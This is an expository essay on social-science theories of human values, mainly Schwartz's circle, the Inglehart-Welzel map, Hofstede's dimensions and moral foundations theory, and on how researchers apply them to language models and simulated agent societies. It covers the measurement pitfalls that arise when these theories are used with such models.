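# Social-science theories of human values in simulated agent societies and in language models

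## Values, value surveys and simulated agent societies

In the social sciences, a value is a broad goal, such as security or benevolence, that a person treats as a guiding principle across situations. Psychologists and sociologists have measured people's values with questionnaires for decades. More recently, computer scientists have applied their lists of values and questionnaires to large language models. Some use them to describe what a model tends to favour, and others to write instructions for simulated characters, each run by a language model, that work, trade, talk and sometimes fight in a shared artificial community. We can learn about benevolence from such a simulation only if instructing a model to "be benevolent" produces something close to what psychologists have measured as benevolence in people.

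### Values, attitudes, norms and traits

Most of this research borrows its definition of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) describes values as goals that people find desirable in all kinds of situations, that matter more to some people than to others, and that work as "guiding principles" in a person's life. He adds that values are beliefs tied to feelings, that people use them to judge actions and events, and that each person ranks them. The ranking matters most for measurement, because almost any act serves some values and conflicts with others, and the trade-off among them guides the act. In his example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but it conflicts with hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Researchers therefore look for a person's value orientation,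 the relative priority of the different values, and record it as a value profile with one score per value. Schwartz lists ten values and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

Attitudes, norms and personality traits are easy to confuse with values. If a villager shares food with a hungry neighbour because the welfare of people close to her is one of the things that matter most in her life, she is acting on a value, benevolence. An attitude is a liking or disliking of a particular thing, such as the village food bank. According to Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, attitudes can be negative as easily as positive, whereas values are mostly positive and closer to a person's sense of self. *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2019) adopts an account in which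 a norm exists for the villager when she perceives that others share their food or expect her to, whatever she herself finds important. A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way, so the villager may share simply because she is generous. One way to tell a trait from a value, given by Steinert (2023) in *Psychology and Value*, is that people cite their values to justify what they did, while a trait can explain an action but seldom justifies it.

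According to Schwartz, most survey researchers accept something like his concept of a value but measure it with questions about attitudes to politics, work or religion. He cites a 1999 study by Clarke and colleagues of a four-item battery designed by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. The battery sorts people into materialists, who give priority to economic and physical security, and post-materialists, who give priority to values such as freedom and self-expression. Replacing the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many respondents counted as materialists. The jobs item yields more materialists when unemployment is high, and the prices item yields more when inflation is high.

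Even a well-chosen value word can mean different things to different people. Hanel and colleagues describe a study that asked people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to think of situations in which a given value is relevant. For equality, some thought of treating all their children alike, some of equal pay for women and men, and some of abolishing racism. It was rare for more than half of the participants in a country to mention the same kind of case. So even in a survey of people, with no machine involved, two respondents can give equality the same score and mean rather different things by it.

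### What an agent is, and one day in its life

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and continues it. An agent is a language model run in a loop with a state (such as what the agent owns and where it is), a memory and a set of allowed actions. The surrounding program stores the state and memory, puts both into the prompt with new information from the environment, and carries out the action in the model's reply. The language model is called the agent's backbone model. An agent society is a simulation in which many agents interact over repeated steps.

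Designs differ mainly in how much software surrounds the model. In Generative Agents, an influential system from 2023, the program stores experiences as sentences and retrieves the relevant ones, and the model condenses them into more general reflections and plans. *The Energy Society* (2026), a study of cooperation among agents that must struggle to survive, instead uses a plain log of past actions, citing earlier work that produced rich social behaviour with such logs in simple settings. The choice matters somewhat for values, because an event that the program leaves out of the prompt cannot affect the next decision.

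A single step is easiest to follow in CIVA, a simulated community that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, built to study how values affect groups of agents. Its residents work in shared factories and must consume a fixed amount of resources every day, or the program removes them. Suppose that one resident, R1, holds four units of resources and that its state contains a line giving priority to the welfare of those around it. (The numbers and the episode are invented; the order of events follows CIVA.)

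1. The program assembles a prompt from R1's state, summaries of the last few days and what R1 can observe this morning, for instance that a resident called R2 is nearly out of resources.
2. The model writes a short assessment of the situation, along the lines of "R2 may not last until tomorrow, and I have some to spare".
3. Residents exchange messages. R2 asks for help, and the model writes R1's answer.
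4. The model picks an action from a menu that includes securing a workplace, exploring, idling, giving and attacking. It picks a gift of one unit.
5. The program updates the state by fixed arithmetic. Leaving the day's earnings aside, four units minus one given and one consumed makes two. The model then writes a summary of the day, which goes into the memory for tomorrow.

Benevolence enters this procedure only as a line of text in the prompt, and no formula links it to the gift. If R1 gives rather than attacks, it is because the backbone model assigned a higher probability to giving, based on that line and the rest of the prompt.

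### The jobs of a value theory

Researchers use a theory like Schwartz's in three ways, and they do not always say which one they are relying on. First, it gives them categories for designing agents. Zhang and colleagues take his ten values and, for each one, instruct agents either to emphasise it or to play it down. Second, it gives them a scale for measuring models. To check how far their instructions had shifted the agents, the same team used the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents say how similar they are to various people, each described by what matters to that person. They also used ValueBench, a set of value tests for language models. Third, it gives them a large amount of human data for comparison. Hanel and colleagues report that people in most countries rank benevolence highest, followed by universalism (concern for all people and for nature), security and self-direction,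 with power lowest, so a researcher can test whether a model produces the same order.

Some of these jobs require more of the theory than others. A designer can use categories that a model interprets oddly, as long as each instruction produces distinct and repeatable behaviour. Comparing a model's scores with human scores requires measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Using one theory for two jobs at once also carries some risk of circularity. A model that has just been told to be benevolent, and then reports that it resembles a person who cares for others, may have done little more than match one phrase to another.

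Agent societies also use social theories that are not about individuals' values. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws on Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people without a government live in fear of one another and will hand power to a sovereign in return for safety. Its agents have food and land, choose each day between farming, trading and fighting, and act mainly to survive. The simulation can show whether anything like a social contract emerges from the conditions Hobbes described. The sociologist George Homans's exchange theory, which treats social life as an exchange of rewards and costs, could likewise shape how agents deal with each other without determining what they value. CIVA combines both kinds of theory. It takes its agents' values from Schwartz, and its environment and several of its outcome measures from Community Resilience Theory, which concerns how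 communities cope with stress.

If a village of benevolent agents outlives a village of selfish ones, the scarcity that the designers built into the village may explain the result as much as benevolence does. Zhang and colleagues note that a shortage of resources raises the need for cooperative values. They vary the values while holding the environment constant, so their comparison is fair within that environment, but it doesn't show how the same values would affect a village with plentiful resources.

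### From written rules to described values

Researchers were building artificial societies long before language models. In a classical agent-based model, simple simulated individuals follow explicit rules, and the modeller watches what patterns emerge from their interaction. These models represented values as numbers. Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues (2024) surveyed approaches to modelling values in *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems* and found that psychological theories were the most popular among modellers because of their extensive empirical grounding. Of the eight models in the journal section that they introduce, four use Schwartz's theory, and three draw on data from the European Social Survey, a large cross-national survey. They also mention the drawback that psychology typically studies values one person at a time, or as averages over persons, and has less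 to offer on what happens between people, which modellers need to know to simulate a society.

Mercuur and colleagues, for example, used the older method to simulate the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of 1,000 and a responder accepts or rejects the demand. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Each agent has two values, wealth and fairness, whose weights always add up to 2, so more weight on one means less on the other. An outcome satisfies wealth in proportion to the money the agent receives. It satisfies fairness fully at an equal split and less as the split becomes more unequal, down to zero when one side takes everything.

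If the proposer demands 700, leaving 300 for the responder, accepting satisfies wealth to degree 0.3 and fairness to degree 0.6. Rejecting satisfies wealth to degree 0 and fairness, by stipulation, to degree 1. In the simplest version of the model, the agent multiplies each satisfaction by its weight and adds the results. A responder with weights of 1 for both values gets 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 from accepting and 1 from rejecting, so it rejects the offer. With weights of 1.2 for wealth and 0.8 for fairness, a responder gets 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84 from accepting and 0.8 from rejecting, so it accepts.

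Small choices in such a model have large effects. Under the multiply-and-add rule, a proposer demands everything if wealth weighs more than twice as much as fairness, and exactly half otherwise. People's demands are spread around a mean, so Mercuur and colleagues preferred a version that divides each weight by the satisfaction of its value. With that version and the best-fitting distribution of weights, the agents demanded 561 on average and accepted 82 per cent of demands, against 562 and 81 per cent for people in first-round play. This shows that the model can reproduce the human figures, not that it predicted them, because the researchers had searched a wide grid of settings for the closest match to those same figures. They also note that an agent with fixed weights never learns, so it cannot reproduce the way people's play changes over ten rounds.

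Readers can inspect every assumption in the model, whatever they think of its fit. It defines fairness as closeness to an equal split, and a critic who prefers another definition can change the equation and run the model again. Arriving at such an equation is not trivial. Heidari, Dignum and Jensen (2018) observed in *Simulation with Values* that Schwartz's values are too abstract to drive behaviour until someone translates them into more concrete values and links those to choices, and that no widely applicable method for doing this existed. They proposed a formal framework and tried it on a simulated fishing village.

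With a language model, the modeller can replace the equation with a sentence. An agent told that it cares more about fairness than about wealth, and offered the same 300 out of 1,000, might refuse because the split is unequal. It might also accept, because a refusal would leave the other player with nothing, which would be unfair too. Both choices fit the description, and the modeller has not chosen between them. The researcher still translates the theory into a description, but the backbone model now adds a second translation, from description to choice, and nobody has written down the rule for it. This lets the agent respond to situations that no one wrote a rule for, including a neighbour's message in plain language. But Melnyk and colleagues end by urging modellers to make their assumptions explicit, and here a central assumption is in the model's weights, the billions of numbers set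 during its training.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) continue the explicit approach in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the grounding of a value, which is what its label means in a given setting, from a value system, which is how much each value counts for a particular agent. The grounding gives every action *a* in a situation *s* a list of numbers **R**(*s*, *a*) for how well the action accords with each value. The value system is a set of weights **W**, and the agent's overall reward is the weighted sum **W** · **R**(*s*, *a*). Their method learns both parts from comparisons between courses of action, and it assumes that members of a society nearly agree on the grounding and differ mostly in their weights. That seems reasonable for some professional settings, such as medicine, but the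 varied examples that people gave for equality suggest that it may not hold everywhere.

A value questionnaire estimates how much weight respondents give each value, and it too requires them to connect the value words to roughly the same acts. Decades of cross-cultural research bear on whether people do this, but we can't assume that a language model does. A category that researchers found in human answers may therefore change its meaning when they use it to describe or steer a model. A model might give benevolence a high score, as most people do, and still attach the word to different acts. If R1 hands over its last unit of resources and starves the next day, it is unclear whether it has shown more benevolence than the psychologists had in mind or something else under the same name.

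## Schwartz's theory of basic values and its questionnaires

Benevolence has a narrower meaning in Schwartz's theory than in everyday English. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz limits it to people one has frequent personal contact with, so kindness to strangers counts as universalism. He also separates benevolence from conformity, which can lead to the same helpful acts but is motivated by avoiding trouble for oneself. A simulated villager who gives away food could be expressing any of these three values, depending on who receives the food and why the villager gives it.

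### From Rokeach's list to ten values

Schwartz built on the work of the American social psychologist Milton Rokeach, who published a survey of 36 values in 1973. Half were goals in life, such as freedom, equality or a comfortable life, and half were ways of behaving, such as honesty or obedience. Respondents ranked the values in each list of 18 by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. Schwartz kept the notion of a guiding principle and reused many of Rokeach's value words, but he had respondents rate the values instead of ranking them, which lets a person give both freedom and equality the top score.

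Schwartz's theory includes rules for how values relate to each other, which a plain list of values lacks. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, regard these rules as the main innovation of his approach and describe Rokeach's list and others like it as "more or less arbitrary". Schwartz and Bilsky, in *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990), worked with seven types of value, among them maturity and enjoyment, and found the same seven in Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States as they had earlier in Germany and Israel. In *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), Schwartz extended the work to 20 countries and identified ten types.

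Schwartz derived the ten values from three requirements that people face everywhere: biological needs, coordination with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, follows from the last two, because people can't interact smoothly or keep a group together unless they hold back impulses that would hurt others. The table gives the goal that defines each value. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the same range into 19 narrower values, which are listed in the last column.

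| Higher-order value | Basic value | Defining goal | Narrower values (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Openness to change / self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Achievement |
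| | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Self-enhancement / conservation | (none) | Keeping up one's public image | Face |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal; societal |
| | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition |
| | Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking social rules | Rules; interpersonal |
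| Conservation / self-transcendence | (none) | Accepting one's own insignificance in the larger scheme | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of the people close to oneself | Dependability; caring |
| | Universalism | Understanding and protection for all people and for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Nobody can prove that a list of basic values like Schwartz's ten is complete. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey had missed, and Schwartz reports that these correlated with the existing values as expected and revealed no new value. This was a fairly weak test, because the analysis began by assigning each added item to one of the ten values.

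### The circle

Schwartz's main claim is that some values conflict and others are compatible. Someone who pursues personal success will often get in the way of helping others, so achievement tends to conflict with benevolence. But success also tends to bring status and authority, which makes achievement compatible with power. Pursuing novelty undermines old customs, so stimulation conflicts with tradition. Tradition and conformity are compatible because both lead people to submit to outside expectations. Placing compatible values near each other gives a circle that runs from self-direction through stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, benevolence and universalism back to self-direction. Tradition shares a segment with conformity but lies further out.

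In summary, the circle places openness to change opposite conservation, and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Psychologists call these four groups higher-order values. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere experience both conflicts, and that conflicts between particular values, such as power and universalism, are nearly as widespread.

Researchers can also use the circle to predict how values correlate with other things, such as attitudes. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that is positive when two scores tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If an attitude has its highest correlation with universalism and its lowest with security, its correlations with the remaining values should fall steadily from universalism to security in both directions around the circle. Schwartz gives an example from the European Social Survey of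 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated positively with universalism and hedonism, and negatively with conformity and tradition.

### The questionnaires

In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 57 value words, each with a short explanation in brackets, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The survey worked less well with adolescents and people with less education, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). It uses short portraits of people of the respondent's own gender and avoids the word "value" in them.

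*Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* quotes a portrait from the 21-item version that begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him" and adds that he likes to do things in his own way. A man who answers that this person is very much like him scores high on self-direction. The newest version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 single-sentence items, three for each of the 19 values. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) quotes the item "It is important to her to care for nature", which measures the nature part of universalism.

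Answers to the PVQ-RR run from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Four of the six options express some similarity and two express dissimilarity, because most people consider most values desirable and need finer distinctions among degrees of similarity. Respondents compare the person described with themselves, rather than the reverse. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that this keeps attention on what the person wants, which is the little that respondents know about them. The German study of patients reversed the scale, with 1 meaning "very much like me" and 6 meaning "not like me at all", so anyone who reuses a version should check its direction. Applying the PVQ-RR's scoring to those answers would make each patient's most important values appear the least important.

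The shorter versions are also less precise. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer items that belong to the same value, with 1 as the maximum. For the ten values, Schwartz and Cieciuch report average alphas of 0.57 for the 21-item version in the European Social Survey, 0.61 for the Schwartz Value Survey, 0.64 for the 40-item version and 0.76 for the PVQ-RR. *Comparing Results of an Exact vs. an Approximate (Bayesian) Measurement Invariance Test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) recounts that researchers who compared countries with the 21-item version could separate only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring values.

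### Centring and what it costs

Some people choose high numbers for almost every portrait and others choose low ones. Researchers therefore centre the scores to see which values matter most to a person relative to the others. They average the person's answers for each value and then subtract the person's average over all items.

Suppose one respondent scores 6 on benevolence and 4 on power, with an overall mean of 5, and another scores 4 on benevolence and 2 on power, with an overall mean of 3. After centring, both score +1 on benevolence and −1 on power. This is a useful correction if the two differ only in how generously they use the scale. But on the PVQ-RR, a 4 means that the power-seeker in the portrait is moderately like the respondent, and a 2 means that he is not like the respondent. The first respondent may therefore care more about power than the second, and centring would remove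 that difference too.

Centring also makes some opposition between values unavoidable. Take ten centred scores that sum to zero for every person. The sum never varies, so its variance is zero. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus the covariances of all ordered pairs, of which there are 10 × 9 = 90. If every score has the same variance *σ*² and the average correlation is *r*, then

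0 = 10*σ*² + 90*rσ*², and therefore *r* = −1/9, or about −0.11.

For 19 values, the same calculation gives −1/18. The scores sum exactly to zero only when each value carries equal weight in the person's average, as in the PVQ-RR, which has three items per value. When the number of items varies between values, the result is approximate. Rokeach's ranking had a similar effect because the ranks of 18 values always add up to 171, so their correlations must average about −1/17.

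Centring ten unrelated ratings with equal variance would give every pair a correlation of −0.11, so that figure for benevolence and power in centred scores is no evidence that they conflict. A correlation of −0.5 would be evidence, and so would a regular pattern in which neighbouring values correlate positively and opposite values negatively, because centring fixes only the average correlation.

Without centring, the average correlation between values can even be positive. Rather than centring the scores, Schwartz and colleagues controlled for people's general tendency to give high or low answers by including it as a separate factor in their statistical model. The correlations among the 19 values then averaged 0.18 in the samples that used the six-point scale. Many people who care more than other people about one value also care more about several other values, and the conflict between values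 shows up mainly in how they rank them.

### From correlations to a map

Researchers check the circular arrangement of values with multidimensional scaling. This method places each value, or each questionnaire item, as a point on a plane so that the higher the correlation between two points, the closer together they are. One way to convert a correlation *r* into a distance is *d* = √(2(1 − *r*)), which gives 0 for a correlation of 1, about 1.41 for a correlation of 0, and 2 for a correlation of −1.

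Suppose, as an example with invented numbers, that among the four higher-order values, neighbours have a correlation of 0 and opposites a correlation of −1. The average correlation is then −1/3, as centring requires for four scores. Neighbours should lie 1.41 apart and opposites 2 apart. Only a square fits these distances, and its corners lie on a circle.

Real correlations never fit this neatly, so the program starts from some arrangement, moves the points, and stops when it can't reduce the mismatch any further. Often only the order of the distances has to match the order of the correlations, with the most highly correlated pair closest together. The directions on the map have no meaning, so researchers may rotate or flip it before comparing it with another. If they have plotted single items, they then draw borders around the items for each value. The borders can bend, which leaves some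 room for judgement.

Schwartz and colleagues report very similar results whether their mapping program started from the circle that the theory predicts or from an arrangement calculated from the data, which suggests that the circle isn't just a product of the starting arrangement. They also made their maps from uncentred answers, so the circle in those samples doesn't come from centring.

### What people's answers show

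Schwartz and Cieciuch ran the largest test of the refined theory, using PVQ-RR answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Local researchers had collected the answers in 32 languages between 2017 and 2020. The samples ranged from 226 people in Romania to 6,867 in the United States, and most were convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to reach.

The 19 values appeared in exactly the predicted order on the map for all groups combined. Schwartz and Cieciuch then rotated each group's map to fit this overall map and calculated how well the two agreed, with 1 as perfect agreement and 0.90 as the threshold for a match. All 49 groups met the threshold on the horizontal dimension, which separates values with a social focus from those with a personal focus. On the vertical dimension, which separates growth from self-protection, 40 groups met it. Of the other nine, Ecuador, Ghana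 and the Philippines fell below 0.85.

In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues placed universalism next to self-direction and benevolence nearer to conformity, as in the original circle, but the data from their 15 samples reversed the two. The order that the later study confirmed seems to be the corrected one, with benevolence next to self-direction. A designer who copies the circle from a 1990s text therefore gives benevolence different neighbours from those in the corrected order.

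The answers also quantify the common human ranking, with benevolence at the top and power at the bottom. The table shows the median of the 49 group averages for selected values, after centring.

| Value | Median of the group averages |
|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | 0.79 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 0.73 |
| Self-direction: action | 0.60 |
| Universalism: concern | 0.50 |
| Security: societal | 0.32 |
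| Achievement | 0.08 |
| Universalism: nature | −0.11 |
| Conformity: rules | −0.26 |
| Tradition | −0.72 |
| Power: resources | −1.33 |
| Power: dominance | −1.40 |

Power ranks far below every other value. Three quarters of the groups averaged below −1.1 for dominance, while three quarters averaged above −0.95 for tradition, the next-lowest value. But a low priority doesn't necessarily mean that people reject a value. In the 2012 samples with the six-point scale, dominance averaged 3.12 after the researchers added the overall mean back in, which is close to "a little like me".

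Schwartz and Bardi, in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001), had found much the same ranking with the older survey. They recommend comparing any group with this common baseline before interpreting its priorities. The advice also applies to language models. If a model puts benevolence at the top and power at the bottom, it shares that pattern with nearly all human groups, so we learn little from it about whose values the model resembles or whether it has any distinctive ones.

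### Criticisms and replies

Critics have long objected that researchers treat the ten values as separate, although the theory describes a continuum. Schwartz compared the values to the colours in a colour circle, which blend into one another, and wrote in 1992 that his "partitioning of the space is arbitrary". Where researchers draw the borders can change what a study finds. Schwartz and colleagues cite research in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who cared about the security of society tended to expect bad consequences from immigration. Concern for personal security was not linked to that expectation, so a single security score would have hidden the difference.

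Schwartz and his colleagues responded to the criticism by defining narrower values, and the resulting 19 form fairly distinct regions. In 80 per cent of the 15 samples, at least 17 of the 19 had their own region. But some values remain hard to measure. In the 49-group study, the three humility items reached a reliability (alpha) of 0.60 in only four groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that low reliability may be unavoidable for humility, because it borders on both self-restraint and concern for others.

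Another weakness of the ten-value version is that two of the tradition items in the 40-item PVQ are about being modest and satisfied with what one has, and neither idea is in the definition of tradition. If a designer puts that definition into a prompt and then tests the agent with this questionnaire, the agent could score low on those two items even if it followed the prompt.

A deeper problem is that the maps come from comparisons between people. They show that people who give power a higher priority than others do tend to give benevolence a lower one. Schwartz's explanation, however, is about one person choosing between values, and a pattern across people need not hold within each person. For example, shoppers who spend more on meat than others do may spend less on vegetables, yet any one of them may buy more of both on payday.

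In the typical human ranking, self-direction and security are both above average in the median group, although they lie on opposite sides of the circle. Opposing values can therefore both be important to the same people. Schwartz can reasonably reply that he claims only that a person can't usually pursue both in the same action; someone may, for example, be adventurous at work and cautious with money. But then evidence for the conflict has to come from individuals' choices, which a map based on questionnaires can't show. The conflict within the individual is the part of the theory that matters for an agent, because its value profile is supposed to guide one decision after another.

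Schwartz's questionnaires support some comparisons between cultures better than others. Schwartz and Cieciuch distinguish two levels of measurement invariance. At the metric level, answers reflect differences in a value equally strongly in every group, so researchers can compare how values correlate with other things. At the scalar level, people with the same priorities also give the same answers whichever group they belong to, so researchers can compare averages. The data met the metric standard for self-transcendence, openness to change and conservation, and came close to it for self-enhancement after some adjustments. They didn't meet the scalar standard for any of these four values. We therefore can't conclude from these data that people in one country value benevolence more than people in another. Schwartz and Cieciuch argue that data from so many groups rarely meet such a demanding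 standard, and that data from smaller sets of countries may meet it.

The self-enhancement values were also hard to distinguish in some places. On one measure of fit, the statistical model that separates achievement, dominance and resources was acceptable in only 22 of the 49 groups, and it tended to fit worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that people make fewer distinctions between kinds of self-interest when they face scarcity and threats to their survival. If they are right, designers who want to compare communities where agents compete for scarce food with human behaviour should be careful about treating achievement and power as separate conditions.

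Part of the variation comes from the questionnaires. A 2013 analysis of teachers in 53 samples, which used the older Schwartz Value Survey, found that the average agreement between each sample's own map of the ten values and the overall map was only 0.525. The corresponding figure for the newer PVQ-RR is 0.953. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60 and found that it measured all 19 values and the four higher-order ones consistently.

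### Why the theory suits the design of agents

Schwartz's theory is a natural first choice among the many that researchers could use to give their agents values, because it is already the standard in neighbouring fields. In the 2026 scoping review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, 34 of the 72 articles that measured values, beliefs or similar characteristics used it, more than used any other model of values.

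Schwartz's theory is also convenient in practice because each value's definition fits into a line of a prompt. The scores describe individuals, so a designer can give every agent its own profile and check it with the same questionnaire that people answer. Because Schwartz specifies which values conflict, the designer can also test whether changing one value affects the others as the theory predicts. For example, an agent made to value benevolence more should value power less. Researchers have begun to look for this pattern in language models.

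The conflicts between values may be the hardest part of the theory to carry over to language models and simulated agents. In people they arise partly from practical limits, because an evening spent on one's career can't also be spent with a sick friend. A language model filling in a questionnaire has no such limits, so it can endorse both success and kindness without giving up either. A simulated agent does have them if its designers restrict its time or resources, and the strength of the conflict then depends partly on how tight those limits are. Schwartz's circle includes no figure for the strength of a conflict, so two teams could use the same ten definitions and still build communities in which achievement and benevolence conflict to very different degrees.

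## Cultural maps, moral foundations and social value orientation

Schwartz's questionnaires measure what matters to individuals. Other theories may be more useful for studying whether a language model answers more like people in Sweden or people in Jordan, or how much an agent would give up for a stranger. Four recur in work on language models: the Inglehart-Welzel map, Hofstede's cultural dimensions, moral foundations theory and social value orientation. The first two describe countries, which causes problems when a designer assigns their scores to a single agent.

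### The Inglehart-Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the World Values Survey (WVS), which researchers have repeated across many countries since the 1980s, to explain how values change as societies modernise. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) summarises the broad trend as a move in many societies from traditional towards secular-rational values, and from survival towards self-expression values. The trend can reverse, as it did in several Soviet successor states after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s.

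These two contrasts are the axes of the map. A country's position depends on only ten indicators, most of them single questions. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the indicators, and *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts them by axis.

| Axis | Indicator | Answer that counts towards the first pole |
|---|---|---|
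| Survival / self-expression | Happiness | Not very happy |
| | Trust | One should be careful about trusting people |
| | Petitions | Would not sign one |
| | Homosexuality | Never justifiable |
| | Post-materialism | Security matters more than self-expression |
| Traditional / secular-rational | God | Very important in one's life |
| | Abortion | Never justifiable |
| | Autonomy | Children should learn obedience and faith more than independence |
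| | National pride | Very proud |
| | Authority | Greater respect for authority would be good |

Researchers convert answers into coordinates using factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scores that account for most of the correlations among many answers. Each respondent receives two such scores, and a country's position on the map is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

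Scores are usually given for countries, but individual respondents have them too. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, use the ten answers to give each agent a high, medium or low level on both axes. Two people can reach the same level through different answers, one through trust and happiness and the other through tolerance of homosexuality and signing petitions, so an agent given only the level lacks information about which answers produced it.

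### Hofstede's country scores

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede found that IBM employees in different countries gave systematically different answers to the same questions about work. He explained the differences with dimensions of national culture, of which there are now six. Power distance is how far people accept unequal power, and uncertainty avoidance is how uncomfortable they are with ambiguity. The other four contrast individualism with collectivism, masculinity with femininity (roughly, competition with care and quality of life), long-term with short-term orientation, and indulgence with restraint.

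His questionnaire, the Values Survey Module, has 24 questions about values. In the 2013 version, the individualism score is

IDV = 35(*m*₄ − *m*₁) + 35(*m*₉ − *m*₆) + *C*.

Each *m* is a country's average answer to a question about the ideal job, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). The questions concern time for personal life (*m*₁), job security (*m*₄), interesting work (*m*₆) and a job that family and friends respect (*m*₉). If these averages are 1.8, 2.0, 1.9 and 2.7, the score is 35 × (2.0 − 1.8) + 35 × (2.7 − 1.9) = 35, plus *C*, a constant that researchers choose to bring the scores into a convenient range. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, set all such constants to zero when they scored language models. These scores can be compared with each other, but their level can't be compared directly with Hofstede's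 published country scores.

One could put a single person's answers into the formula. But Hofstede chose questions whose averages vary together across countries, and that doesn't guarantee that the answers go together within a person. Inferring something about individuals from figures for groups is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose that five people in each of two countries rate two aspects of a job from 1 to 7, where, unlike in Hofstede's questionnaire, a higher number means more important. (The numbers are invented.)

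| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A: time for personal life | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Country A: interesting work | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Country B: time for personal life | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Country B: interesting work | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Country B has the higher average on both aspects, so it looks more individualist. But everyone there who rates one aspect above 4 rates the other below 4, so nobody cares a great deal about both personal time and interesting work. A designer who relies on the averages might still give an agent from country B both traits. In 6 of the 25 possible pairs of one person from each country, the person from country A cares more about personal time.

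Something similar happens with real data. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey in the role of real respondents from 30 countries. When the prompt gave only gender, age and birth year, the simulated country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and adding more personal details did not consistently improve it. The models' answers were almost no help in predicting how individuals within a country differed. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries, without a language model, gave more accurate country averages than any of the prompts. Larger models may do better, but a prompt that names only a country contains no information about how its inhabitants differ.

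Researchers also use Hofstede's dimensions to test how well models represent national cultures. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' country scores with the published ones on all six dimensions. The models' scores clustered near the middle of almost every scale. A model can therefore look fairly accurate for a country whose published scores are also near the middle, without representing that country any better than the rest.

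### Moral foundations theory

Moral foundations theory covers only moral judgement. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed it to explain why cultures, and political camps within a culture, disagree about what is wrong. They proposed that moral judgements arise from a few psychological foundations, which every culture develops in its own way. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). For example, a person who condemns a harmless but disgusting act may be relying on sanctity.

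The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire scores individuals on 30 items, six for each foundation. For half the items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, is to deciding whether something is right or wrong. For the rest, they rate how much they agree with moral statements. A person's score for a foundation is the average of their six answers.

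A 2023 revision of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire split fairness into equality and proportionality (the idea that people should get what they have earned) and increased the number of items to 36. In a simulated village, one agent might divide a harvest equally and another might divide it by hours worked, and both could justify their choice as fair.

Researchers dispute whether the foundations are distinct everywhere. When critics fitted the five-factor model to answers from many countries, the fit was often poor. Some prefer a simpler division, with care and fairness on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other. The theory's defenders can reply that the original items were at fault, since some depend on ideas more familiar in the United States than elsewhere. The revision was partly a response to such problems, and its developers tested it in 19 populations. But they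 changed both the items and the number of foundations, so we can't tell from a better fit whether the old items or the old number of foundations was wrong.

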